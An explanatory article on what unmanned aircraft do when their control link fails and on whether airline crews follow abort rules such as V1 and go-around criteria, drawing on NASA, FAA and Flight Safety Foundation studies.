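Large unmanned aircraft, such as cargo planes flown by a pilot on the ground, share the sky with airliners. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart by telling pilots when to turn, climb and descend, and the pilot on the ground passes these instructions to the unmanned aircraft over a radio or satellite connection called the command and control link. If the link fails, the controller can no longer direct that aircraft and has to move others out of its way, which requires knowing where it will go. Operators therefore load a contingency plan before take-off that sets out what the aircraft will do if the link fails.

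### From a weak signal to a landing

A NASA study by Sakakeeny, Thipphavong and colleagues, *Initial Assessment of Lost Command and Control Link Procedures*, describes what happens next:

1. The signal weakens. The aircraft waits for a set "decision time" before it treats the link as lost, so that a brief dropout doesn't set off the whole procedure.
2. The aircraft changes its transponder code to 7400. A transponder is a radio that answers radar with the aircraft's code and altitude, and it works independently of the control link.
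3. The aircraft usually stays on its present route for a set period, which gives controllers time to clear the way.
4. It then follows its preprogrammed route, which may lead to the original destination, another airport or a holding point.
5. If the link returns, the pilot and the controller agree how to get back to normal. Otherwise the aircraft lands itself or, if it can't, ends its flight at a place the operator chose beforehand.

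A 2020 working paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization set the decision time at 30 seconds within 30 nautical miles of the departure or arrival airport, and at four minutes elsewhere. In 2023 the US standards body RTCA published guidance, DO-400, that also covers the route. An arriving aircraft flies as far as its last clearance allows and completes its published arrival route if it has already joined one. It then flies to the start of its filed approach, follows the approach and lands.

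Sakakeeny and colleagues want procedures for a lost control link to have three qualities. Controllers and other pilots should be able to predict what the aircraft will do (predictability), the procedure should work in many situations (robustness), and the aircraft should land safely even if something unexpected happens, such as a change in the weather (survivability).

### The older rule for crewed aircraft

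The 2020 working paper built on the rules for crewed aircraft that lose their voice radio, because controllers already know them. The US version is 14 CFR 91.185, a federal aviation regulation. A pilot in clear weather continues by sight and lands as soon as practicable. A pilot in cloud flies the route the controller last assigned. If the controller was instead steering the aircraft by compass headings, the pilot goes straight to the point those headings were leading to. A pilot with neither flies the route the controller said to expect or, failing that, the one in the flight plan.

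The rule for altitude is similar. On each part of the route, the pilot flies at the highest of three altitudes: the one last assigned, the one the controller said to expect, and the minimum for that part. For example, a pilot assigned 7,000 feet climbs to 9,000 where mountains raise the minimum to 9,000.

Controllers can work out the route from their own records without any new message, because they gave the instructions themselves. This is less reliable in clear weather, when the pilot may choose a nearby airport that the controller didn't expect.

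A lost-link route is harder to infer because the operator wrote it. The FAA has let public agencies fly unmanned aircraft under individual certificates. These certificates weren't designed to give controllers lost-link routes and have no standard layout, so a controller may not find the route in time even if it is there (Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues, 2019, *Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements Terminal Human-in-the-Loop Simulation*). In earlier discussions with FAA researchers, controllers cared more about knowing the procedure than about which one the aircraft followed.

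### How soon a controller notices

A controller watching twenty aircraft may not immediately see that one has changed its code. Dean, Lubkowski and colleagues (2012), in *Unmanned Aircraft System Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology*, estimated how often the aircraft would make its first manoeuvre before the controller noticed. They were graduate students at George Mason University, working for the non-profit research organisation MITRE. They fitted a curve to controllers' reaction times from a MITRE experiment and drew 200,000 random times from it. On their curve, the probability that a controller still hasn't noticed after $t$ seconds is

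$$P(T > t) = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{t-3}{56.7}\right)^{1.14}\right]$$

The average time to notice was 57 seconds. In the procedure they tested, the aircraft made its first manoeuvre after three minutes, and in 2.6% of trials the controller hadn't noticed by then. The same formula gives results for other waiting periods:

| Time before the first manoeuvre | Controller hasn't noticed |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 37% |
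| 2 minutes | 10% |
| 3 minutes | 2.6% |
| 4 minutes | 0.6% |

These figures depend heavily on the shape of the curve. When Dean and colleagues replaced it with a bell curve that had the same average and a standard deviation of 30 seconds, the share at three minutes fell from 2.6% to practically zero. The model also left out the pilot's phone call to the controller, which might arrive first, and it used 7600, the code for radio failure, so it doesn't show how well controllers notice 7400.

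In the model, a controller who noticed the lost link already knew what the aircraft would do next. Dean and colleagues used a separate simulator to explore what happens when the controller doesn't know. They put an unmanned aircraft and three others on crossing paths at 35,000 feet. If the unmanned aircraft was unresponsive but predictable, the simulated controller kept the usual five nautical miles around it. If it was also unpredictable, the controller kept fifteen, a distance based on interviews with controllers, and doubled the vertical separation. The simulator could keep all the aircraft apart only when the unmanned aircraft was predictable.

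That result is suggestive, but the simulator was a poor substitute for a human controller. It moved many aircraft slightly, whereas a person would move a few aircraft further, and it made the most manoeuvres when the unmanned aircraft was responding normally.

### How long a controller needs with the route

Once controllers know the route, they still have to enter it in their computer, move other traffic and warn neighbouring controllers. Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues measured this with ten working controllers in *Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements En Route Human-in-the-Loop* (2020). Each controller handled simulated high-altitude traffic in 14 scenarios of about half an hour, in a sector based on airspace east of San Francisco.

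The researchers varied two delays. Controllers received the lost-link route either one or four minutes after the aircraft changed its code to 7400, and the aircraft turned either two or four minutes after that. The researchers also varied how controllers received the route: the pilot read it over the radio, a manager handed over a printed copy, or it appeared on the controller's computer, ready to accept.

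| | On the computer | Printed copy | Read out by the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to finish entering the route | 63 seconds | 110 seconds | 228 seconds |
| Workload caused by the lost link (1–10) | 3.5 | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| Effectiveness of the delivery method (1–10) | 8.8 | 5.6 | 5.0 |

The route had seven elements. When the pilot read it out, the controller had to write it down, read it back over a busy frequency and type it in. Many controllers who had only two minutes were still entering it when the aircraft turned.

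Getting the route sooner wasn't always better. Controllers rated overall safety at 6.9 out of 10 when the pilot read out the route after one minute, and at 8.5 when the pilot waited four minutes. Some said one minute didn't give them enough time to prepare. With the computer method, they rated safety above 9 for either delay.

Thompson and colleagues recommend giving controllers the route within two minutes, then allowing no turn for at least four more. The four-minute minimum has better support because it is based on how long controllers took to complete their entries. Nearly all entries were finished within seven minutes, although the slowest took more than ten. The two-minute limit is a judgement, since the experiment tested only one and four minutes, and they accept up to four in the body of the report. Controllers' ratings didn't clearly favour the longer wait before the turn, and some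 controllers said they felt less pressure than they would with real traffic.

If a cargo plane cruising at 214 knots loses its link at 10:00, it changes its code at 10:04, after the four-minute decision time. The controller receives the route at 10:06, and the plane may not turn before 10:10. By then it has flown about 36 nautical miles without anyone being able to give it an instruction.

The experiment had each aircraft turn at a named point on its route. The researchers had considered having it turn after a fixed time, but then nobody could predict exactly where it would turn, and the controller might have to correct the route several times. For example, if the headwind were 30 knots stronger than expected, an aircraft due to turn in four minutes would turn two nautical miles short of the expected place. With a named point, neighbouring controllers' computers also have the right route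 from the start.

Even the computer method depended on the controller noticing that the route had arrived. One controller never entered the route because he missed the small "T" that signaled it.

### Which procedure disturbs traffic least

The NASA study by Fern, Rorie and Shively, *UAS Contingency Management*, compared procedures in a busy sector that feeds traffic into Los Angeles. Twelve retired controllers worked ten runs of 17 minutes each, two under each of five conditions:

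- nothing went wrong;
- the aircraft lost its link and turned back to base after one minute;
- it lost its link and turned back after eight minutes;
- it lost its link, kept to its course and returned to its planned altitude;
- it lost oil pressure and immediately began an emergency landing.

The researchers expected sudden or large manoeuvres to cause the most trouble, but they found no significant differences in how often aircraft came too close, how quickly controllers accepted new traffic, how far and how long aircraft flew through the sector, or how controllers rated their own workload. When asked to rank the four contingencies, however, controllers preferred the aircraft that kept to its course, followed by the late turn, the early turn and the emergency landing.

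The lack of significant differences is weak evidence that the procedure doesn't matter, because each condition had only 24 runs. Aircraft came too close about 20 times with the early turn and 11 times with the emergency landing, a gap that could be due to chance or reflect a real effect. Fern and colleagues add that these controllers knew the sector well, that every run included an unmanned aircraft, and that the FAA had already agreed to most of the procedures because they were designed to limit disruption.

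Researchers in the FAA's 2019 study tried to make lost-link routes as familiar as ordinary ones by adding them as notes to the published arrival, departure and approach procedures for Oakland and Hayward in California. Five pairs of controllers then handled twelve lost-link scenarios in which they could still talk to the pilots. In some, an aircraft that lost its link after take-off flew to a named point and came straight back to land. In others, it first made one full turn in a holding pattern, to give controllers more time.

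Controllers rated these procedures effective, and Thompson and colleagues concluded that published notes are a workable way to inform controllers. They accept that only some airports may need a holding turn, but want each airport to use its own procedure consistently.

A simple, standard route can still be a bad one. Sakakeeny and colleagues simulated 99 cargo flights along nine routes to Fort Worth Alliance Airport in Texas, next to the very busy Dallas–Fort Worth airport. They ran these flights through recordings of about 4,700 real flights from one morning. Because the recorded aircraft couldn't react, the researchers could count how many a controller or pilot would have had to move.

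On the standard lost-link route from Shreveport, the plane flew directly over Dallas–Fort Worth. It came within five nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically of a median of eight aircraft, compared with seven if it continued on its flight plan. A detour around the busy area reduced the median to four. A controller could easily have predicted both the standard route and the detour, so filing the detour before take-off would have been better.

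### Why file a worse route?

An aircraft's software might find a better route after the link fails, because it could use the latest information on fuel, wind and nearby traffic. In the Fort Worth simulations, planes on the same route met from zero to eight other aircraft, depending on when they flew. An operator who files a route hours ahead can't know how many the plane will meet.

The argument for sticking to the filed route anyway goes as follows:

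1. Controllers can't move the aircraft, so they have to move the others.
2. They need several minutes' notice of its route to do so.
3. The aircraft can't give them that notice for a route it has only just chosen.
4. They therefore have to keep traffic away from everywhere it might go, or risk guessing wrong.
5. This does more harm than the better route does good.

The FAA's timings support the first two premises well. The fourth follows from geometry. If the cargo plane flies a known, straight route at 214 knots for four minutes, and the controller keeps other aircraft five nautical miles away, the controller has to clear about 220 square nautical miles. If the plane could turn in any direction at any moment, the area would be about 1,170 square nautical miles, more than five times as large.

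The fifth premise is a matter of degree. Suppose the filed route takes the plane near six other aircraft and an improvised one takes it near three. If the controller has a 1% chance of failing to move each aircraft in time on the filed route and a 5% chance on the improvised one, the expected number of failures is 0.06 and 0.15 respectively. The filed route is safer, although it passes twice as many aircraft. If the improvised route passed only one aircraft, it would be slightly safer, at 0.05. As with any penalty for changing a plan, whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much others have arranged around the plan.

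I think the third premise is the most likely to change. Controllers took about a minute to deal with a route on their computer, so an aircraft that could send them its new route four minutes before turning would lose little by improvising. The pilot on the ground can't send that route for the aircraft, even with a copy of its software, because the copy wouldn't have the aircraft's latest sensor readings.

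Garmin's emergency autoland system, designed for small crewed aircraft whose pilot can't continue, already works partly this way. During the emergency, it chooses a suitable airport and runway based on factors such as weather, terrain and fuel, then flies there and lands. It also sets the transponder to 7700, the general emergency code, and broadcasts its plan over the radio in a synthetic voice. Its first use in a real emergency was reportedly in December 2025, when a King Air landed near Denver.

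An unmanned aircraft with a working voice radio could do something similar, but a spoken announcement is best kept short. "Landing at Denver in nine minutes" is easy to follow, but controllers in the FAA's en route study struggled with a seven-element route even when a person read it out. Landing a few minutes after the first announcement also gives controllers less time than they seemed to need in those experiments. Autoland is a good model for emergencies in which waiting is dangerous, but an aircraft that has lost only its link can usually wait safely.

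### A storm across the filed route

Suppose the cargo plane has lost its link, and twenty minutes later a thunderstorm builds across its filed route. If the plane stays on that route, the controller knows where it is going and can keep everyone else away, but the plane may not survive. Flying around the storm would be safer for the plane but would make its path harder to predict.

None of these simulations tested a storm. Sakakeeny and colleagues chose a day with very little stormy weather, and the FAA's en route study left out even changes of altitude. The closest test came in the FAA's terminal study, when the wind changed after an aircraft had lost its link. The operator had filed an arrival for the expected wind, so the aircraft approached against the new flow of traffic. Controllers can plan around that kind of mismatch, because the filed route is inconvenient for them but still safe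 to fly.

In a severe storm, the aircraft should leave the filed route, because avoiding a crash matters more than being predictable. The operator could plan for this by filing a second route in advance, with a rule for choosing between the two, such as "if the weather radar shows a storm on the next leg, turn south at point B". A controller who didn't know which route the aircraft would take could keep both clear. In the earlier example, this would require clearing at most 440 square nautical miles, less than half the area needed for an aircraft that might go anywhere.

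The rule for choosing between a plan's branches should depend on something the controller can also see. If the aircraft changes route because its radar shows a storm that the controller's display doesn't, the controller will expect the wrong route. Each extra branch gives the controller more to remember, so a plan with ten branches might be hardly more useful than no plan.

Operators can also update the lost-link route in flight while the link still works. If the forecast worsens at 9:30, the pilot can send a new route to the aircraft and to controllers. Otherwise, if the link fails, controllers may clear traffic from the old route while the aircraft flies the new one. Even an ordinary instruction from a controller can make a contingency plan out of date. Thompson and colleagues note that after a controller turns an aircraft, its existing lost-link procedure might take it through restricted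 airspace, and they recommend research on how pilots could check for this.

### Several aircraft losing link together

A failed satellite or ground station could cut the control links to many aircraft at once. The terminal study included two lost links that partly overlapped in time, one on an arriving aircraft and one on a departing aircraft. The en route study never had more than one lost link at a time, and it recommended testing several at once, particularly where the aircraft's lost-link procedures conflict.

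The en route timings suggest that controllers would soon run out of time. If each entry takes the average time and the controller handles one aircraft at a time, four minutes is enough to enter one route that a pilot reads out, or three that arrive on the computer. With five aircraft, the computer method would take more than five minutes and the voice method 19. The controller would also have to keep the rest of the traffic separated meanwhile.

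Standard procedures may also send aircraft to the same place. In the Fort Worth study, the standard lost-link routes from all four directions led to one point, UKW, and then to the same runway, because only one runway end had the equipment the researchers assumed an unmanned aircraft would need. Each simulation sent eleven planes along one route, ten minutes apart, so the researchers didn't test what would happen if several arrived together.

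A rough calculation shows the risk. Suppose $n$ aircraft reach UKW at random times within the same half hour, all at the same altitude and at 150 knots. To stay three nautical miles apart, they have to arrive at least 1.2 minutes apart. The probability that they all do is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1.2\,(n-1)}{30}\right)^n$$

The chance that some aircraft arrive too close together is about 8% with two aircraft, about 40% with four and about 93% with eight. This could happen even if every operator filed a sensible route and every aircraft followed it perfectly, because the controller couldn't slow any of them down.

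If eight aircraft improvised without being able to communicate, they might all choose the same convenient airport, and the controller wouldn't know which one. It would be better to check their contingency routes against one another before the flights, as drone operators' suppliers do with ordinary flight plans. Aircraft that share a satellite or ground station could have different holding altitudes, with set times for leaving them. Someone has to approve the plans as a set, because a rule that is safe for one aircraft may not be safe for a fleet.

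### When the aircraft doesn't fly its contingency plan

In April 2006, a Predator B that US Customs and Border Protection was using to patrol the Mexican border crashed near Nogales, Arizona. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, the pilot's console had locked up, and he switched control to a second console before matching its levers to those on the original. One lever was in the position that cuts off the fuel, so the engine stopped.

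The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but didn't know why. He cut the link to start the lost-link procedure, which was supposed to make the aircraft climb to 15,000 feet and fly a set route until he regained contact. Without engine power, it continued to descend. It also shut down equipment, including the transponder, to save its battery, so controllers lost its code and altitude.

The contingency plan was written for an aircraft whose control link had failed but whose engine still worked. The transponder is supposed to keep working when the link fails, but it needed electrical power. With both the link and the engine out, neither the plan nor the transponder signal that would have announced it could work, and a controller relying on the filed route would have expected the aircraft to climb.

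In August 2010, a US Navy MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, lost its control link but could still fly, and it entered restricted airspace around Washington. Fern and colleagues cite it as an example of an aircraft that didn't follow its preprogrammed procedure as its crew expected. The Navy blamed a software fault. A controller who trusted the procedure might have cleared traffic from the wrong airspace, which could be worse than having no planned route and keeping traffic well away from the aircraft.

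Controllers therefore need to keep comparing the aircraft's track with its filed route, and conformance monitoring can alert them when the two diverge. But the alert comes only after the aircraft has left the route, so they may have very little time to respond. The separation they should keep before any alert depends on how often aircraft fly their lost-link routes correctly. We can't estimate that from two well-known failures without a count of all lost links, including those where the aircraft followed its filed plan.

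## Abort rules and whether crews follow them

An uncrewed aircraft that loses its control link follows its contingency plan automatically unless something is broken, but pilots on board have to choose to carry out a plan and may choose not to. An abort rule is a decision made in advance to give up an action for a prescribed alternative if a certain condition occurs. For example, an airline may tell its pilots to break off a landing if they are more than 10 knots too fast at 500 feet. At that height pilots have less than a minute before touchdown, are busy flying, and want to land, so it is a bad time to weigh the options.

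The rule could help other people too. If crews follow it, a controller who knows the rule and can see the aircraft's speed should be able to foresee an abort.

### The takeoff decision speed

Before every takeoff, an airline crew looks up or calculates a speed called V1. Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, define it as the highest speed at which the pilot can take the first action to stop and still halt within the distance allowed. Aviation regulations add a second condition, that an aircraft losing an engine just before V1 must still be able to take off. The calculation goes roughly as follows:

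1. The crew enters the aircraft's weight and flap setting, the runway's length and surface, and the wind, temperature and air pressure.
2. For each possible speed, the software works out how much runway the aircraft would need to reach that speed and then stop.
3. It also works out how much the aircraft would need to reach that speed, lose an engine, continue accelerating and climb to 35 feet.
4. V1 is a speed at which both distances fit. If there isn't one, the aircraft has to take off lighter or use another runway.

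In a simplified version, with $v$ as the speed at which the engine fails,

$$\text{stop} = \frac{v^2}{2a} + 2v + \frac{v^2}{2b} \qquad\qquad \text{go} = \frac{v^2}{2a} + \frac{u^2 - v^2}{2c} + 300$$

Here $a$ is the acceleration with both engines, $b$ the deceleration under braking, $c$ the acceleration on one engine and $u$ the lift-off speed. The term $2v$ allows two seconds before the brakes take full effect, and the 300 metres is for the climb to 35 feet. Suppose $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 2, 3 and 0.8 metres per second squared, the lift-off speed is 76 metres per second (148 knots), and the runway is 2,200 metres long.

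| Speed when the engine fails | Runway needed to stop | Runway needed to take off |
|---|---|---|
| 97 knots | 1,140 m | 2,970 m |
| 136 knots | 2,180 m | 2,070 m |
| 146 knots | 2,490 m | 1,800 m |

At 97 knots the pilot has to stop, because the aircraft would run out of runway before it could fly, and at 146 knots the pilot has to continue the takeoff. Between about 131 and 137 knots either choice works, so the crew would set V1 in that range. The right choice changes from stopping to continuing within a few seconds as the aircraft accelerates. A pilot who tries to stop at 146 knots, about 10 knots past the limit, runs off the end of the runway at about 80 knots.

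Crews therefore decide before the takeoff roll when they would abort. One pilot calls out "V1" as the aircraft reaches that speed, and the captain usually takes their hand off the thrust levers so they don't pull them back by habit.

In the early 1990s the FAA and the aviation industry published the *Takeoff Safety Training Aid*, which reviewed 74 cases from 1959 to 1990 in which an aircraft overran the runway after its crew rejected the takeoff. More than half of the crews had begun to stop above V1. Only about a quarter of the cases involved a loss of engine thrust, the failure V1 is designed around. Burst tyres and other wheel problems accounted for nearly as many. According to the review, crews could have avoided about 80% of the overruns, mostly by continuing the takeoff.

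These figures don't measure how often crews break the rule. The review covered only overruns, so it left out every crew that burst a tyre above V1 and correctly kept going. Crews also get little practice at high-speed rejections. The same review estimated that crews reject about one takeoff in 3,000, and that only about 2% of those rejections happen above 120 knots. That is about one high-speed rejection in 150,000 takeoffs, which is more takeoffs than most pilots make in a career.

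The rule against rejecting a takeoff after V1 applies only if the aircraft can fly, as two accidents show. In 2008, tyres burst on a Learjet taking off from Columbia, South Carolina. The captain tried to stop after V1, and four of the six people on board died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) partly blamed her decision, which went against her training. In 2017, the nose of an MD-83 taking off from Ypsilanti, Michigan, wouldn't rise when the crew pulled back on the controls. The aircraft couldn't fly, so the captain rejected the takeoff, although it had passed V1. It overran the runway, but all 116 people on board survived, and the NTSB endorsed his decision.

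### Landings that crews should have broken off

There is much more evidence about landings. To abort a landing, the crew performs a go-around, in which they stop descending, add power and climb away. Most airlines require one if the approach isn't "stable" by a certain height, usually 1,000 feet in cloud and 500 feet in clear weather. Airlines check up to eight criteria, which Campbell, Zaal and colleagues list in *Go-Around Criteria Refinement for Transport Category Aircraft*. The aircraft should be close to the correct path and speed, descending no faster than 1,000 feet per minute, with its wheels and flaps down and its engines above idle.

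According to Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017), about 4% of approaches are unstable, and crews break off only about 3% of those. In every 1,000 approaches, then, crews break off about one of the 40 or so that are unstable and continue the other 39, against the rule.

A controller who expected every unstable approach to end in a go-around, as the rule requires, would be wrong 97% of the time. Crews are still fairly predictable because they usually land, but the prediction has to come from their habits rather than the rules their airlines have announced.

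The 3% figure is old. Blajev and Curtis took it partly from a review presented in 2011, and they add that agencies speaking off the record gave rates of 3% to 5%. Campbell and colleagues cite 3% in their later work. No newer industry-wide count seems to be public, although Blajev and Curtis called for an annual one.

The count also depends on what airlines record. Most rules require a go-around if the aircraft breaks a single criterion, but many monitoring programmes report an approach only if it breaks more than one. A couple of airlines told the project that their compliance was close to 100%. This shows that crews can follow the rule if those airlines counted approaches the way others do, but it is much weaker evidence if they counted only the worst ones.

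### What the 83% refers to

Supporters of the rule often say a go-around could have prevented 83% of one kind of accident, but they disagree about which kind. In their executive summary, Blajev and Curtis apply the figure to runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the end or side of the runway. Flight Safety Foundation's *Go Around Decision Making & Execution Project* (2017), a paper for a regional safety group, does the same. But the background chapter of the main report says go-arounds could have prevented more than 80% of all approach and landing accidents, a broader group that also includes crashes short of the runway.

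The summary claims that go-arounds could prevent 54% of all aviation accidents, which is 83% of the 65% that happen during approach and landing. But if the 83% refers only to runway excursions, as the summary's own description suggests, the 54% doesn't follow. Excursions make up only 33% of accidents according to the same report, so go-arounds could prevent at most about 27% of all accidents.

Many runway excursions also follow a stable approach. Curtis, in *Go Around Decision Making*, counts 277 aircraft that veered off the side of the runway while landing and 243 that overran the end. According to the main report, 66% of the first group and 37% of the second were stable until the landing. Unstable approaches therefore preceded about 48% of these excursions. Since only about 4% of approaches are unstable, this suggests that an unstable approach is roughly 20 times as likely to end in an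 excursion as a stable one, if the two sets of figures describe similar flights.

Pilots would struggle to learn from experience that landing from an unstable approach is riskier. Suppose that one stable approach in a million ends in a runway excursion and that an unstable one is 20 times as likely to end in one. A pilot who flies 300 approaches a year, 12 of them unstable, and always lands would have an excursion from an unstable approach about once in 4,000 years. Each safe landing would seem to confirm that continuing was fine.

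### Why pilots continued

The Presage Group, a firm that studied pilots' decisions for the Foundation, surveyed 2,340 pilots online. Each recalled either their last go-around or the last time they had continued an unstable approach. Pilots who had experienced only one of these in the past five years described that one. About half had experienced both, and the survey assigned them at random to describe one or the other, so that the comparison wouldn't simply be between cautious pilots and bold ones. These are some of the results for that half:

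| | Went around | Continued |
|---|---|---|
| Judged the approach risky or unmanageable (1–6) | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| Thought afterwards that they had decided wrongly (1–6) | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| Reported wind shear (a sudden change in the wind) | 20% | 13% |
| Reported a runway with water, snow or similar on it | 12% | 6% |

*Inspiring the Decision to Go Around* (Smith, Jameson and Curtis, 2013) reports the reasons pilots gave in hindsight for continuing an approach or going around. Those who continued put most weight on their own experience and on how well the crew worked together. They reported moderate influence from colleagues' pressure and from reluctance to deal with a go-around, and almost none from company pressure, which they rated about 1.3 on average on a scale from 1 to 4. Someone else in the cockpit had urged a go-around in 56% of the accounts in which the crew went around, but in only 13%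 of those in which it continued.

Smith and colleagues conclude that the pilots who continued were less aware of their situation and so underestimated the risk. But the table would also fit if their approaches were in fact less dangerous. The survey could randomize which event a pilot recalled, but not what the pilot had decided or how bad the weather was. The events were also about three years old on average, and pilots who had landed safely may have remembered them as less dangerous than they were.

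Managers seldom correct pilots for continuing unstable approaches, partly because few managers know about the habit. Of 128 airline managers Presage also surveyed, only 27% were willing to estimate the industry's compliance rate, and their average estimate was 20%. Pilots who had continued an unstable approach said their companies had neither clearly criticised nor supported them.

### Is the rule too strict?

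Pilots may be wrong to ignore the rule, or the rule itself may be bad. Smith and colleagues asked 1,754 of the surveyed pilots when they would personally go around. More than 80% saw no need to go around at 1,000 feet if they were flying slightly more than 10 knots too fast. They were stricter about straying from the correct path. By 500 feet, only about 10% would have tolerated a deviation larger than the industry's limit.

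An exception in the Foundation's older guidance also weakened its main rule. Most approaches had to be stable by 500 feet at the latest, but a crew circling to another runway could straighten up as late as 300 feet. A pilot could reasonably conclude that 300 feet was safe enough.

On the other hand, pilots who thought the limits unrealistic also tended to regret having continued. If crews were replacing a crude rule with better judgement, we would also expect them to break off the worst approaches. But Blajev and Curtis point out that the 97% includes the most dangerous approaches, some of which end in accidents.

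### Testing the limits in simulators

Researchers from the FAA and NASA tried to find out where the limits should be. *Development of Possible Go-Around Criteria for Transport Aircraft*, by Campbell, Zaal and colleagues, describes the first of three experiments, in which 36 airline pilots had to land on a wet runway with a tailwind from 55 different starting conditions. They started at 500, 300 or 100 feet, in some cases too fast, too high, off to one side or descending too quickly. They weren't allowed to go around, however bad the starting conditions, so the researchers could see which landings actually went wrong.

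Landings from 300 feet were about as good as those from 500, but those from 100 feet were significantly worse. Excess speed did the most harm. However, the landings from 300 and 500 feet are not fully comparable, because aircraft starting at 300 feet were never more than half a "dot" (a mark on the cockpit display that shows deviation) off the correct path, while some at 500 feet were one and a half dots off. In a second experiment, with 24 other pilots, aircraft started one dot off at both heights, and wind affected the landings more than anything else that was varied.

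Campbell and colleagues then proposed a shorter list of criteria for a compulsory go-around at 300 feet: a speed more than 10 knots above target or any speed below it, a position at least a full dot off the path in either direction, or a terrain warning. In the third experiment, the same 24 pilots used this list while the simulator pushed their aircraft off course below 500 feet. They mostly rated the criteria acceptable after each run, but at the end 40% were still uncomfortable waiting until 300 feet. The researchers later added a check on engine power.

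These pilots knew something would go wrong, flew every approach by hand, and had no passengers or schedule to worry about. The results are good evidence of what a skilled crew can recover from, but weaker evidence of whether a tired crew would obey the new limit.

Blajev and Curtis had already proposed a 300-foot limit for a different reason. An aircraft coming down at 1,500 feet per minute, twice the normal rate, with its engines idling may need eight seconds to regain power. It would lose

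$$\frac{1500}{60} \times 8 = 200 \text{ feet}$$

and still have 100 feet to spare. They would keep checks at 1,000 and 500 feet, but let the crew continue if it could still correct the problem in time. One pilot would call out the aircraft's state at each check on every approach, including good ones. If pilots speak up only when something is wrong, silence can mean either that all is well or that nobody has looked.

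A lower limit would probably improve compliance, but it would give controllers less warning. At a normal rate of descent, an aircraft is about 43 seconds from the ground at 500 feet and 26 seconds at 300.

### The dangers of going around

Going around carries risks of its own. A pilot rarely does it, perhaps once or twice a year on short routes and once every two or three years on long ones. Blajev and Curtis report that about one go-around in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's limits or running low on fuel. They also reviewed 64 go-arounds from accident and incident reports and judged 43 of them risky. Pilots had mishandled 34 of those, and air traffic controllers were responsible for the risk in 8. Investigators chose these 64 cases because something went wrong, so the proportions among them don't apply to ordinary go-arounds.

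Hesitation was one warning sign. Crews had delayed the decision in 39% of the most dangerous cases, but in only 8% of the moderately dangerous ones. Setting a rule in advance should reduce these delays, if the crew accepts the rule.

A crew should break off an approach when landing from it is more dangerous than going around and trying again. The Foundation says it doesn't yet know when that is the case. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose landing from every unstable approach causes 20 accidents per million approaches, with the worst tenth of approaches accounting for 16 of them, while going around and trying again causes 10 per million.

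| Policy | Accidents per million unstable approaches |
|---|---|
| Land from all of them | 20 |
| Break off all of them | 10 |
| Break off only the worst tenth | 5 |

With these numbers, following the present rule would be much better than what crews do now, and following a narrower rule would be better still. Pilots would be taking too many risks and the criteria would cover too many harmless approaches, so both complaints would be correct.

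Strict enforcement would also give controllers many more go-arounds to handle. In data from almost 500,000 flights, crews went around on about 2.9 of every 1,000 approaches, for all reasons. If they had also abandoned the 39 per 1,000 that were unstable but continued, the rate would have been about 42. At a runway with 40 landings an hour, that would mean more than three go-arounds every two hours instead of one every eight or nine hours, unless the threat of a go-around led pilots to fly steadier approaches.

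### The published missed approach

Controllers can cope with a go-around partly because they know where the aircraft will go. The chart for each instrument approach, one that pilots can fly in cloud, includes a "missed approach", a route to follow if they don't land:

1. The crew adds power and climbs, pulling in the flaps and wheels in stages.
2. The aircraft follows a published track to a published altitude, and the crew tells the controller that it is going around.
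3. If it receives no other instructions, the aircraft flies to a named point and circles there.
4. The controller fits it back into the queue of arrivals, or the crew diverts to another airport.

The published route for an aborted approach is like a lost-link route, except that the radio still works and the controller can change the plan. Blajev and Curtis advise controllers to keep to the published route unless they have a pressing reason not to, and to announce any different route before the approach begins. They also want the routes to be simple, without early turns or conditional instructions.

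Controllers can easily foresee the route an aircraft will take if it goes around, but not when it will need to. In five of the eight risky cases attributed to controllers, the controller had misjudged the gap between an aircraft taking off and another that unexpectedly went around. In four of these, the two aircraft came too close together. A controller who has watched hundreds of unstable approaches end in landings may understandably clear the next takeoff.

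A late go-around also weakens the protection the route offers, because its designers check for hills and buildings on the assumption that the climb starts no later than a specified point. About 15% of go-arounds in the flight data began below 200 feet, the usual minimum height for a standard instrument landing, and 7% began below 50 feet. In the United States, approaches flown by sight have no published missed approach, so pilots depend on the controller for a route.

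Returning to the queue also delays other flights. At 40 landings an hour, each aircraft takes up 90 seconds. If the returning aircraft goes in ahead of 20 others with no gaps between them, it delays each of them by 90 seconds, or half an hour in total.

### Checklists for crises in surgery

Operating rooms offer a cleaner test of whether crews follow steps set in advance. In *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists* (2013), Arriaga and colleagues put 17 surgical teams through 106 simulated emergencies, such as cardiac arrest and severe bleeding. Each team handled some emergencies with crisis checklists and the others from memory. Teams missed 6% of the critical steps with the checklists and 23% without them.

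If an emergency had ten critical steps and a team missed each one independently at these rates, a surgeon who relied on the anaesthetist to have done all ten would be right about 7% of the time when the team worked from memory and 54% of the time when it used a checklist.

The trial compared the same teams with and without the checklists, which the survey of pilots couldn't do. But it measured whether teams carried out steps in a simulator, not whether patients survived, and the teams knew whether they were using the checklists. The surgical teams forgot steps they agreed with, and a checklist can remind them. Many pilots, however, remember the go-around rule but think it doesn't apply to their current approach, so a reminder alone would probably help them less.

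### What automation would change

Manufacturers already automate part of the reminder. An Airbus system warns the crew at 400 feet, and again at 200, if the runway is too short for the aircraft's speed and height. A Honeywell system announces "unstable" between 450 and 300 feet. Blajev and Curtis think such alerts may be the single most effective improvement, because they don't depend on a junior pilot being willing to challenge the captain. But the crew can still ignore them, as they can a collision warning.

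Software could instead fly the go-around whenever the aircraft failed to meet a criterion. Overconfidence and pressure from colleagues would no longer affect the decision, and the aircraft would follow the published rule. But the software would also enforce any flaws in the criteria. Pilots now ignore limits that are too strict, whereas software would break off harmless approaches along with dangerous ones. Airlines would therefore need to correct the criteria before automating them.

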